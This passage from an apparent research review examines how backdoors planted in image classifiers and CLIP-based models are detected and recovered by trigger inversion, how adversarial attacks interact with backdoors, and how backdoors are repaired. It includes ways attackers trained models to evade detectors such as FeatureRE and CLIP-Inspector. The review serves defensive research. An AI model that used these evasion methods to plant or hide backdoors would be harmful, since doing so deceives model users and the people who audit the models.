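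The searches mostly recovered only the triggers' colours. When the researchers planted triggers in different colours, the spots usually had similar colours to the triggers, except when the trigger was random noise. For the multicoloured square trigger, the patches that worked best looked very different from the square. A black-and-white trigger produced no clear spots in a model that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes, because pandas are also black and white. Patches cropped from stronger adversarial examples still succeeded 89% and 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the planted trigger, but looked nothing like it.

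### Searching from a single image

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, removed the person from the procedure. Their method, SmoothInv, takes one clean image x and a candidate class t, and runs PGD on the smoothed classifier:

minimise −log G(x + p)ₜ over p, subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε

SmoothInv used 40 noisy copies, 400 steps and a size limit of 5 or 10 on the perturbation p. The search uses a single image, with no mask or size penalty. Other clean images are used only after this search, to identify the target class. SmoothInv repeats the search for each class, adds each resulting p to these images, and picks the class whose p causes the model to assign many of them to that class. It cannot identify the target by comparing sizes, as Neural Cleanse does, because every p has the same size limit.

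The carry-over rule identified the correct class in all four backdoored models that Sun and Kolter studied. Changes computed for other classes hardly worked on new images, which is also evidence that the successful changes used the backdoor. But Sun and Kolter did not run a comparable test on clean models and left detection to future work, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

The four models' triggers differ greatly in size. The table gives average success rates for changes found from a single image, with the target class known in advance. The L2 size is the average distance between a clean image and the same image with the planted trigger.

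| Planted trigger | Its L2 size | Its own success | PGD, no smoothing | SmoothInv with denoiser | SmoothInv without denoiser | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, 1,126 pixels | 47.5 | 100% | 36% | 72% | 88% | 12% |
| Square, 900 pixels | 25.1 | 54% | 54% | 83% | 88% | 16% |
| Nine pixels | 3.1 | 99% | 84% | 92% | 99.5% | 0% |
| One pixel | 1.0 | 80% | 85% | 94% | 99.5% | 0% |

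Smoothing added 52 percentage points for the polygon and 34 for the square, but only about 15 for the two tiny triggers, where PGD on the original classifier already did well. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because SmoothInv kept the best result from four noise levels and two limits for each image. The Neural Cleanse figures are for a single image, much less data than Wang and colleagues gave it.

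The two smallest triggers were the easiest to recover. Both were in a fixed place near the top left corner and fit easily within an L2 limit of 5, so the search could include the complete trigger and still change other pixels. The polygon and the square exceed the L2 limit of 10, so no search within that limit could reproduce them in full. Their functional recovery depended on the backdoor responding to a smaller perturbation.

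The noise seems to help by hiding most of the ordinary image features but not the backdoor, which leaves the trigger as the obvious way to raise the target class's score. At σ = 0.25 without a denoiser, the nine-pixel model classified only 2.8% of clean images correctly, but the planted trigger still worked 95% of the time. At σ = 0.5, the trigger worked 40% of the time without the denoiser and 2% with it, probably because the denoiser treats a few isolated pixels as noise.

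This conflicts with the earlier work, in which Sun and colleagues saw no clear pattern unless they used a denoiser. That work had a different goal, to produce pictures that a person could interpret, and a different attack, which used strong noise and an untargeted search. Sun and Kolter also found that the denoiser gave more distinct patterns for the 900-pixel square, although the changes found without it succeeded more often.

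The recovered patterns partly resembled the planted triggers. For the polygon, SmoothInv produced a concentrated green area on the traffic sign, matching the trigger's colour and the part of the image where the attacker had placed it. For the nine-pixel and one-pixel triggers, it drew small, high-contrast patterns in the top left corner, recovering the triggers' position and part of their appearance without any information about where they were. For the 900-pixel square, which the attacker had placed at random, it scattered small red, green and blue spots whose positions varied between images. Sun and Kolter call the results extremely similar to the planted triggers, but they judged this by eye and acknowledge that SmoothInv did not recover the exact pattern even for the nine-pixel trigger.

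They also tried to defeat their own method, first with a trigger made of a 10 × 10 patch of random noise. The denoiser version failed because the denoiser removed the trigger even at the lowest noise level. The version without a denoiser still found changes that worked 65% of the time, or 91% with a limit of 20. They then trained the nine-pixel model to give the correct label whenever a triggered image was noisy. This lowered the planted trigger's success rate to 93%, and SmoothInv still found changes that worked 89% of the time.

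### One change for many images

The third addition is to use many images in the search itself. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) look for a single δ that works on 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's task. They designed the method for CLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers and classifies an image by finding the class name whose list is most similar to the image's. In the models they tested, a contractor adapts CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves the image and text networks unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text for each image. The backdoor is in that extra network.

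For each candidate class c, the search solves

minimise −(1/n) Σᵢ [ l_c(xᵢ + δ) − max over k ≠ c of l_k(xᵢ + δ) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

where l_k(x) is the similarity between the image and the text for class k. The bracket is the lead of class c over its strongest rival. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the same difference, but caps the lead that counts, whereas this one keeps rewarding a larger lead. CLIP-Inspector makes one pass over the images in batches of 32, which takes about 32 steps. It then measures how often δ works on images that it did not use in the search. A class looks suspicious if this rate is high and the loss was low, each compared with the other classes, and the model counts as backdoored if the top class lies more than two standard deviations above the mean.

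Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 40 backdoored and 10 clean models across ten data sets. It missed two backdoored models and raised one false alarm, for a reported accuracy of 94%. It named the correct target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. Ten clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, and the threshold of two standard deviations could produce many false alarms. If the scores of 50 classes followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed that threshold in about two thirds of clean models. The scores in these clean models evidently did not follow that distribution, but those in other clean models might. The detector also received a list of at most 50 candidate classes that always included the target.

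The older methods did much worse:

| Method | AUC | Target classes found, of 40 | Other classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 97% | 37 | 3 |
| Tao and colleagues | 69% | 24 | 55 |
| Neural Cleanse | 50% | 4 | 140 |

This comparison provides little evidence about small hidden patches. Three of the four attacks change the whole image. These are Blend, WaNet and BadCLIP (which trains a faint pattern together with the extra network). The fourth changes 1,600 pixels, about 3% of the image, by at most 8/255. CLIP-Inspector's L∞ limit suits changes spread over a large area, while the two older methods look for changes to few pixels. The comparison therefore tested each method on the kinds of triggers that best fit CLIP-Inspector's search.

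In ablations on BadCLIP models, changes found with the margin loss worked 91% of the time, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for simply raising the target class's score. With all three losses, changes computed for other classes worked only about 5% of the time. The margin loss therefore recovered a better trigger, but testing the changes on new images would have revealed the target class with any of the three losses.

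The evidence on sharing across images is harder to interpret. Success fell from 95% with 1,000 images to 89% with 500 and 60% with 100, but if the batch size stayed at 32, a single pass over 100 images also allows only four steps. Using all 1,000 images in batches of 64, which halves the number of steps, gave 88.5%, so the drop from 1,000 images to 500 could be due to the smaller number of steps alone. Better evidence comes from batches of one image, which allow 1,000 steps but gave only 76% success, so averaging the gradient over several images does seem to help.

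A repair experiment gives the best evidence of functional recovery. Jindal and colleagues retrained the models on correctly labelled images carrying the recovered change, much as Wang and colleagues had done. The planted triggers' average success rate fell from 84% to 6%. It was 65% after retraining on plain images, 53% with random noise added, and 47% with a change recovered for the wrong class. The 1,600-pixel trigger adds little evidence, because retraining on plain images reduced its success rate to 8%. For BadCLIP, however, the right-class change reduced the success rate to 8%, while the wrong-class change left it at 60%.

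These results don't show that the recovered changes match the planted triggers. The paper reports that images with the recovered changes are about as similar to the originals as images with BadCLIP's trigger are, but this measures how faint both changes are, and two equally faint patterns can be entirely different. For Blend, an exact match is impossible because the planted pattern is at least ten times as strong as the 4/255 limit on the recovered change.

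An attacker who knows about the method can make the backdoor respond to a narrower range of patterns, but the planted trigger then works less often. Jindal and colleagues continued training BadCLIP models on slightly altered triggers with the correct labels, so that only the exact pattern would work. The planted trigger's success fell from 99% to 64%, while the recovered changes still worked 70% of the time on average. They count eight of the ten models as detected, after excluding one whose recovered change worked on only 31% of images. They included another with a rate of 32%, and excluding it too would lower the total to seven.

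## Measurements of ordinary adversarial examples on backdoored models

A backdoor already provides a way to push images into one class, so PGD might exploit it even though the attack isn't designed to look for backdoors. If it does, a defender could run ordinary PGD and check which class the model assigns to the attacked images. Researchers have tested this by counting how many attacked images land in each class, and by comparing the network's internal activations under attack with those the planted trigger produces.

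### Backdoors as bait

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planted backdoors, which they call trapdoors, to protect a model from adversarial attacks. The model's owner chooses a label that attackers might aim for, trains the model to associate a trigger with that label, and records the neuron activations that the trigger produces in a late layer. When the model is in use, a filter compares each input's activations with this record and flags the input if they are too similar.

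A targeted attack on an ordinary model finds one of the model's natural weaknesses. A trapdoor adds a weakness that works on almost any image and is meant to need a smaller change than the natural ones, so gradient descent should tend to find it. Shan and colleagues support this with a formal analysis of the activations. In their experiments, the filter detected adversarial examples made by PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and several others with high accuracy, and the trapdoors barely affected normal classification.

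The basic version of the test assumes an attacker who treats the model as unprotected, so it shows that an attack can use a backdoor without being designed to. But the owner of a trapdoor can choose a trigger that attacks are likely to find, whereas someone hiding a backdoor wants attacks to miss it. The filter compares activations, so a match does not mean that the adversarial image contained the trigger's pattern. Some adversarial examples must also avoid the trapdoor, because shortly before publication an outside collaborator helped to design attacks that weakened the defence.

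Shan and colleagues also report that trapdoors resisted recent methods for detecting backdoors, so a backdoor can attract ordinary adversarial attacks and still evade detection.

### Where untargeted PGD ends

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class rather than a particular one. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran such an attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a clean model, about 10% of the attacked images ended up in each class. In models backdoored with WaNet, whose trigger is an image warp, more than 40% ended up in the backdoor's target class. Mu and colleagues saw the same effect when they made each of the ten classes the target in turn, so it did not depend on one class being easy to reach.

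They also planted backdoors that change each class to the next one up. These have no single target class, but the most common result still matched the label the backdoor would have given. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* and reported the effect for every kind of backdoor they tried, including patches.

Mu and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear classifiers whose trigger P is added to the image. If r is the adversarial change, the share of its length that lies along P is at least

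(√2 − 1)A / √( (√2 − 1)²A² + (A + c)² ), where A = ℓ‖P‖² and c = √2·K / (e^τ + K)

Here ℓ is the number of poisoned images, K is the number of classes, and τ is now the margin by which the classifier separates the clean training images. They conclude that r is very similar to P, but the bound is too weak to show this. The bound on their cosine stays below 0.383 however large A becomes, which allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between r and P. A cosine of 0.383 is still far above chance, because two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the theorem doesn't cover the case where the trigger's gradient vanishes, as it did for the strict nine-pixel detector, because a linear classifier has no thresholds.

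Two studies from 2026 disagree with the claim that the effect is universal. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found the target among the least common results of untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that the answer depended on the trigger and the number of classes. All three groups tested WaNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned:

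| Study | Network | Accuracy on clean images | PGD limit and steps | Attacked images ending in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Variant of ResNet-18 | 94% | Tuned for each backdoor | Over 40% |
| Abad and colleagues | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | 79% | 8/255, 20 steps | 1% |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | Vision transformer | About 95% | 8/255, 5 steps | 38% |

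Abad and colleagues attribute their result to untargeted PGD crossing the nearest class boundary, and to the backdoor's region not being close to most images. The number of steps doesn't readily account for the disagreement, because an attack with only five steps should depend even more on the nearest boundary, yet it reached the target far more often in the transformer.

The strength of the backdoor is a more likely explanation. The planted WaNet trigger worked 99.5% of the time in Mu and colleagues' model but only 60% of the time in Abad and colleagues'. In the transformers, the share of attacked images that ended in the target class fell from 38% to 11% when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training images instead of 10%. But backdoor strength can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abad and colleagues also saw no drift with a 3 × 3 white square, which worked 97% of the time. Mu and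 colleagues tuned their perturbations separately for each backdoor and don't state the limits, so they may have allowed larger changes for patches.

The choice of target class also matters. Abad and colleagues used class 0, aeroplanes, as the target in every model, and they don't report which classes untargeted PGD reaches in their clean models. A share of 1% is well below an even spread across classes, which suggests that something besides the backdoor's failure to attract adversarial examples lowered it. Their networks may confuse few images with aeroplanes. Mu and colleagues included a clean model and used ten different targets, which rules out this kind of explanation, so their evidence for an effect in their own models is stronger than the evidence against it in other models.

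### Which triggers attract the attack

Karayalçin and colleagues tested more kinds of trigger than the other two groups, using models from a public collection. The table below comes from their counts for models with 10% poisoning. Each count is based on 3,200 clean images. The SSBA trigger is a faint hidden pattern that differs between images, and the BPP trigger slightly reduces the number of colours.

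| Planted trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20% | 8% | – |
| Trojan Attack patch | 18% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Blend | 19% | 0.2% | – |
| Input-Aware | – | 0% | – |
| SSBA | 16% | 0.1% | 70% |
| WaNet | 38% | 4% | 5% |
| BPP | 21% | 41% | – |
| Even spread over classes | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

For five of the six triggers on CIFAR-10, between 16% and 21% of the attacked images ended up in class 0. The share changed little for most triggers when only 1% of the training images carried the trigger. These transformers may therefore assign nearly a fifth of attacked images to class 0 whether or not they contain a backdoor, but the comparison includes no clean transformer to settle this. WaNet's share stands out clearly, as does BPP's with 5% poisoning, at 59%.

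With 100 or 200 classes, PGD sends few images to the backdoor's target class in most models, with a few large exceptions. These exceptions all involve faint triggers that cover the whole image, which PGD can imitate within an L∞ limit. But even two backdoors with the same kind of faint trigger can give very different results. On Tiny ImageNet, 70% of the attacked images ended in the target class in the SSBA model with 10% poisoning, compared with 4% in the model with 5% poisoning, although the planted trigger worked about 99% of the time in both.

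A defender can infer little about whether a model is clean from the absence of drift towards one class. Drift is more informative, but only if the defender knows how often attacks reach that class in comparable clean models.

### Targeted PGD without a clean comparison

A defender can also aim PGD at each class in turn. Abad and colleagues aimed it at the known target class and counted how often it succeeded. These are their results for ResNet-18 with a limit of 8/255:

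| Images | BadNets patch | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 97% | 99% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 73% | 83% | 7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 34% | 92% | 51% | 11% |

Abad and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that alternative triggers are common. But targeted attacks also succeed on models without a backdoor, as Carlini and Wagner's did. Abad and colleagues tested the planted triggers on clean models and found that the target class appeared no more often than chance. This shows that the planted triggers need the backdoor, but it doesn't show that the changes found by PGD need it.

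Running the same targeted attack on a clean model, or aiming it at the other classes of the backdoored model, would help show whether the attack found the backdoor or an ordinary adversarial example. Jindal and colleagues made the comparison across classes for their shared perturbations and found a large gap between the target class and the others. Abad and colleagues report neither comparison, so ordinary adversarial examples could account for all of their 98% success rate with the CIFAR-10 patch. They acknowledge that success alone does not show which of the two an attack found.

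The Tiny ImageNet row suggests that the choice of trigger may matter. A limit of 8/255 rules out anything close to the white square, but it lets PGD add a weaker version of the Blend picture, which shifts pixels by at most 51/255. The difference between 34% and 92% is what we would expect from this mismatch of norms. However, the same two triggers show no such difference on CIFAR-100, and each figure comes from one trained model.

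The Input-Aware column also seems inconsistent with the idea that any backdoor makes the target class easy to reach. In the CIFAR-10 model, the planted trigger worked 88% of the time, but PGD succeeded on only 22% of images. The training that ties each Input-Aware pattern to its own image may also make the classifier less responsive to PGD. PGD's success rate rose to 94% with a limit of 32/255, but such a loose limit also allows many ordinary adversarial changes.

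Each perturbation in these experiments was also computed for a single image. Abad and colleagues define a trigger as any rule that changes images slightly and usually produces the target label. Running targeted PGD on each image is such a rule, so many clean models also have triggers by this definition. Abad and colleagues say that finding one alternative pattern that works on many images would be the strongest evidence, but they leave that search to future work.

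### A direction for the backdoor

To find out whether an attack uses the backdoor, Abad and colleagues look at the 512 numbers, or features, that the network computes just before its final layer. Write φ(x) for the features of image x. They average the features of clean images, average the features of the same images with the planted trigger, and take the difference:

d = (mean φ(triggered) − mean φ(clean)) / ‖mean φ(triggered) − mean φ(clean)‖

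This d is the backdoor's direction. They then add it to the objective of PGD, which now maximises

−L(x, t) + β·(φ(x) · d)

The second term, weighted by β, rewards changes that move the features along d. Computing d requires the planted trigger, so this guided attack is useful for research, but a defender cannot use it to search an unknown model.

To validate the direction d, they moved the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along it in a model with the white square. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance and almost 100% at the end. This rise is nearly guaranteed, because the final layer is linear and d points from images that the model classifies correctly to images that it assigns to the target class. Moving the features along the average difference between real aeroplanes and other images would probably produce a similar rise.

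An adversarial example can align with d in a late layer largely because its features now resemble those of the target class. Suppose, for illustration, that the target class is aeroplane, and that one feature measures how much an image resembles an aeroplane while a second responds only to the trigger. If the planted trigger raises the first by 3 and the second by 4, then d = (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary adversarial example that raises only the aeroplane feature has a cosine of 0.6 with d, although it doesn't use the trigger feature. The same problem affects a measurement by Mu and colleagues, who found that the late-layer features of adversarial examples came closer to those of triggered images after a backdoor was planted. For WaNet, the average distance fell from 48 to 16. Since many of those adversarial examples were classified as the target class, some of that fall would occur even if they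 didn't use the trigger's features.

The guidance did not make the attack more successful either. In Abad and colleagues' ResNet-18 results with a limit of 32/255, plain targeted PGD did at least as well as the guided attack in all twelve combinations of data set and trigger. On the Tiny ImageNet patch model, plain PGD succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 89% for the guided attack. The guided attack produced higher alignment with d, so attacks did not need the extra alignment to work. This is compatible with plain PGD reaching the target class partly by other routes.

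This uncertainty also affects their results on repaired models. When they applied two published backdoor-removal methods to CIFAR-10 models, the success rate of the planted triggers fell to between 8% and 21%. The guided attack still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images, and the researchers conclude that the backdoor survived. That may be true, but a perfectly repaired network would also remain vulnerable to targeted attacks of that size.

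### Do alternative triggers have to exist?

Abad and colleagues claim to prove that planting a backdoor inevitably creates alternative triggers. A network compresses a large image into a few hundred features, so many different images must have nearly the same features. The planted trigger shifts the features along d. They argue that other changes to the image can therefore produce the same shift, and these changes are alternative triggers. They compare the network to a hash function, which also maps many inputs to the same output. Designers of hash functions make such collisions hard to find, but nobody does this for backdoors.

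The conclusion depends heavily on how they define the backdoor's region. At one point they define it as the set of all features that the final layer assigns to the target class. Genuine photographs of aeroplanes lie in that region, and so do ordinary adversarial examples. Under this definition, other ways into the region certainly exist, but they need not involve the backdoor.

Under a narrower definition, which counts only patterns that a person would call a different trigger, compression does not guarantee that other triggers exist. The nine-pixel detector reduces nine numbers to one, but with a threshold of 4, the many patterns that activate it are all close copies of its checkerboard. Compression also doesn't guarantee that the other activating inputs are valid images, that they lie within the search limit, or that one pattern will work on many images.

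A backdoored model can have many alternative triggers that are useless to a defender because no search can feasibly find them. One example is the 600-bit colour patch whose pixels the network checks with a one-way function. If the function's output has 256 bits, about 2³⁴⁴ patches will pass the check on average, but finding even one is infeasible.

Qiao and colleagues and Popovic and colleagues recovered patterns that each worked on many images. These patterns are better evidence that alternative triggers are common in practice.

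### Looking at earlier layers

Karayalçin and colleagues also use the difference between triggered and clean images, but they compute it at every layer, which makes it easier to separate the backdoor from the final decision. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, called the class token, collects information from the others through a series of layers, and the model bases its answer on this token.

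The researchers first tested whether the direction matters to the backdoor. For a direction r of length 1, they changed the weight matrices W that write to the tokens to

W − r rᵀ W

so that these layers could no longer write anything along r. In 33 models where the planted trigger worked at least 90% of the time, its average success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The direction is clearly necessary for most of these backdoors. It isn't always specific to them, though. In one CIFAR-100 model with a Trojan Attack patch, recall fell from 90% to zero after the change while overall accuracy stayed near 82%. This figure appears to refer to the target class, in which case the model had also stopped recognising genuine images of that class.

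They then ran PGD on clean images and measured the change v that it caused in the class token at each layer. The cosine between v and r is 1 if the attack moves the token in exactly the backdoor's direction and 0 if the two are unrelated. The following averages are for CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, separately for images that ended in the target class and images that ended elsewhere:

| Planted trigger | Layer 7, target class | Layer 7, other classes | Layer 11, target class | Layer 11, other classes |
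|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| WaNet | 0.72 | −0.18 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| BadNets patch | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Trojan Attack patch | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

For BPP and WaNet, attacks that reached the target class already moved the token in the backdoor's direction in the middle of the network. For the two patch triggers, attacks that reached the target class looked no different at layer 7 from those that didn't. They resembled the backdoor only near the end of the network, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute mostly to the images being classified as the target class. PGD therefore seems to exploit the faint, spread-out triggers of BPP and WaNet, but to reach the patch models' target class as it would in a model without a backdoor.

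This is the most direct evidence on whether ordinary PGD uses a patch backdoor, and it suggests that PGD does not, at least with an L∞ limit of 8/255 in these transformers. It also shows why the late-layer measurements on convolutional networks are hard to interpret. The comparison uses only 22 images that reached the target class for the Trojan Attack patch, but 243 for the BadNets model.

### Starting from a triggered image

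The results differ when PGD starts from an image that already contains the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues ran 15 steps of untargeted PGD away from the target class. In the CIFAR-100 models, between about 20% and 50% of the images returned to their original class, although the attack could have moved them to any of 99 classes. The change in the class token now pointed strongly against the backdoor's direction in the late layers, even for patch triggers. In the BadNets model with 10% poisoning, the average cosine at layer 11 was −0.82 for images that returned to their original class and −0.70 for the rest.

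The strict nine-pixel detector helps explain the asymmetry. It gives no gradient on a grey image, but on the complete checkerboard, following its gradient can weaken it. PGD can therefore find a backdoor's mechanism much more easily when the trigger has already activated it. However, changing the nine pixels by the limit of 8/255 lowers z only from 5 to 4.72, which would leave this detector active. In a real network, PGD must suppress the signal partly through other pixels or units. Some of the negative cosine also comes from leaving the target class, as in the earlier measurements.

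Karayalçin and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues (2025) in which PGD needed substantially more steps to change the label of a triggered image than of a clean one. They suggest that the extra steps go into reversing the backdoor's internal signal. This could help a defender recognise triggered images as they arrive, but not someone who has only the model and therefore no triggered image to start from.

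### Training on adversarial examples

If adversarial examples activate a backdoor, training a model to label them correctly should weaken it. Mu and colleagues tested this by generating untargeted adversarial examples from clean images. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on these examples with the correct labels, then on the clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, this reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch from 99.9% to 1.7%, while fine-tuning on clean images alone left it at 99.3%. For WaNet, the success rate was 5% after both rounds of fine-tuning and 77% after fine-tuning on clean images alone.

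The result for the patch is surprising given the measurements in transformers, and it suggests that the adversarial examples interfered with the backdoor in these convolutional networks. But the comparison with plain fine-tuning does not show why, because training on adversarial examples changes a network more than training on images it already classifies correctly, and that larger change might disrupt a backdoor the examples never activated. Jindal and colleagues controlled for this by also retraining with a change recovered for the wrong class, but Mu and colleagues did not include an equivalent control.

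Abad and colleagues seem to report the opposite, but they measured whether their guided attack still worked after fine-tuning, while Mu and colleagues measured whether the planted trigger still worked. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models on correctly labelled examples from the guided attack, and on CIFAR-10 the attack's success rate stayed above 95% for three of the four triggers. A model can lose its backdoor and still be easy to attack with PGD, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

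Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor when the triggered images are still in the training set, as it did with Weng and colleagues' sticker. Mu and colleagues instead fine-tuned an already backdoored model on images without the trigger, so nothing in that data reinforced the backdoor. Repairing a model with adversarial training therefore requires data that are free, or nearly free, of the trigger. When Mu and colleagues had to select such images from the poisoned CIFAR-10 training set, the BadNets patch still worked 11% of the time after the repair, compared with 1% when they started from clean data.

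## Experiments with triggers that are not fixed patches

A trigger search can return only the kinds of change its formula allows, so Neural Cleanse, which searches for a mask and a pattern, cannot reproduce a warp such as WaNet's. Later researchers allowed more kinds of change so that one method could cover many triggers. This wider search finds more backdoors, but it can also fool a clean model in more ways.

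### One form of search for each form of trigger

In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested how well existing methods handle triggers they were not designed for. The triggers were polygon patches, two Instagram filters that recolour the whole image, and WaNet. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the share of models each method judged correctly. For filters, ABS has a separate mode that looks for a single linear rule for changing the colours.

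| Method | Patch, all classes | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter mode | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

The filter mode does well on Nashville, which a linear rule can imitate, but not on Toaster. The two older methods also failed on WaNet. In one WaNet model, Neural Cleanse found a pattern that covered so much of the image that it looked no more suspicious than an ordinary object of the target class. The best filter that ABS found for the same model worked on only 20% of images.

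A defender could run several searches in turn, one for each known kind of trigger. Cheng and colleagues describe this as common practice, but it works only if someone has already written a search for the attacker's kind of trigger. Each additional search also increases the chance of flagging a clean model by mistake.

### Learning the form from captured triggers

BEAGLE learns what a trigger looks like from examples. Cheng and colleagues assume that someone has caught an attack in progress and saved ten triggered images from each attacked model. The analyst also knows the source and target classes and has 100 clean images and a network that generates realistic images. BEAGLE separates each triggered image into a clean image and a trigger. A better estimate of one improves the estimate of the other, so the method refines them in turn. It also requires the extracted trigger to work on other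 clean images.

BEAGLE tries two descriptions of the trigger. One is the mask and pattern from Neural Cleanse. The other, meant for filters and warps, calculates each new pixel value from the 3 × 3 block of old values around it:

x′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

Here j runs over the nine pixels in the block, and every pixel i has its own weights and its own offset bᵢ. A simple colour filter puts the same weight on the central pixel everywhere and zero on the other eight. Shifting the picture sideways by half a pixel takes a weight of ½ on the central pixel and ½ on the pixel beside it. A smooth warp needs weights that change gradually across the image, and a penalty on abrupt changes encourages this. The formula is very flexible, with 30,720 unknowns for a 32 × 32 colour image, compared with 4,096 for a mask and pattern.

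BEAGLE then summarises the extracted triggers to guide its search for triggers in other models. In one set of TrojAI models, the polygons had an average area of 1,317 pixels and a standard deviation of 284. The new search does not penalise masks of 1,033 to 1,600 pixels but steeply penalises any other size, whereas the penalty in Neural Cleanse always grows with mask size. The summary is necessary because each model has its own trigger. Applying the extracted triggers directly to images for other models gave an accuracy of only 60% for patches and 58% for WaNet.

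For patches, the guidance mainly reduced false alarms. Cheng and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse and tested the result on 181 models with patch backdoors and 1,056 clean models. The share of clean models flagged fell from 16% to 4%, but detection of backdoored models also fell, from 94% to 85%. The paper reports that accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, but this is largely because most of the models were clean. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, accuracy would have risen only from 89% to 91%.

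The gain was much larger for subtler triggers. In 13 tests with warps, blended pictures and other subtle triggers, ABS missed 249 of 370 backdoored models on its own and 30 with BEAGLE's guidance. However, the guidance always came from other models with the same kind of backdoor, so BEAGLE helps only after someone has noticed an attack of that kind. A defender who has only the model and some clean images cannot use it.

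### Constraining features instead of pixels

A search doesn't need captured triggers if different triggers have similar effects inside the network. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, looked for such an effect in the last convolutional layer. They found that a small set of features has nearly the same values across triggered images, while the other features still vary with the images' content.

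Their method, FeatureRE, looks for this shared region. Let A be the part of the network up to the last convolutional layer and B the rest. FeatureRE trains a second network F to transform images while it learns a mask m over the features:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L( B( (1 − m)·A(xᵢ) + m·v ), t ) over F and m

where v is the average of A(F(x)) over the clean images. This resembles the Neural Cleanse formula, except that the mask now selects features instead of pixels. Three limits apply:

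- F may change the images only slightly.
- The features under the mask must be nearly the same for all transformed images.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

F is a network that turns images into images, so it can warp them, recolour them or draw a patch, and can treat each image differently. F also ties v to features that a change to the image can produce. FeatureRE flags a model as backdoored if pasting v into the features of clean images gives the target class more than 80% of the time. This final check uses pasted features, not transformed images, so the method can flag a model without having found a trigger that works on images.

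The researchers compared FeatureRE with methods that search over pixels, using CIFAR-10 models. The table shows how many of 20 models each method flagged.

| Method | BadNets patch | Filter | WaNet | Input-Aware | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

The patch was a 3 × 3 yellow square in a corner. FeatureRE and K-Arm both found every patch backdoor, and K-Arm raised no false alarms. FeatureRE's advantage is on the other triggers, especially the Input-Aware ones.

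A repair experiment suggests that the mask picks out features the backdoor depends on. When the researchers reversed the sign of the masked features in CIFAR-10 models, WaNet's success rate fell from 98% to 0.04%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92%.

An attacker can weaken FeatureRE by training the model so that the triggered features depend on the rest of the image. This reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%, which a customer might notice.

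### Searching for the right representation

The same group took another approach a year later. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and pattern but let the search choose the representation of the image in which to apply them:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p )

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. A suitable φ can turn a trigger that covers the whole image into a change to only a few numbers, so that a small mask can contain it. For example, faint stripes change every pixel but only a few numbers in a representation that lists the strength of each spatial frequency.

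Two networks learn φ and its inverse during the search. Converting an image with φ and then back must return almost the same image, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the changed image must look similar to the original. UNICORN also has a condition much like FeatureRE's, that the features the trigger sets must lead to the target class even when the other features come from a different image.

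The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern in some representation. This assumption holds for patches and filters, and at least approximately for warps. It fits Input-Aware triggers less well, and the researchers did not test those.

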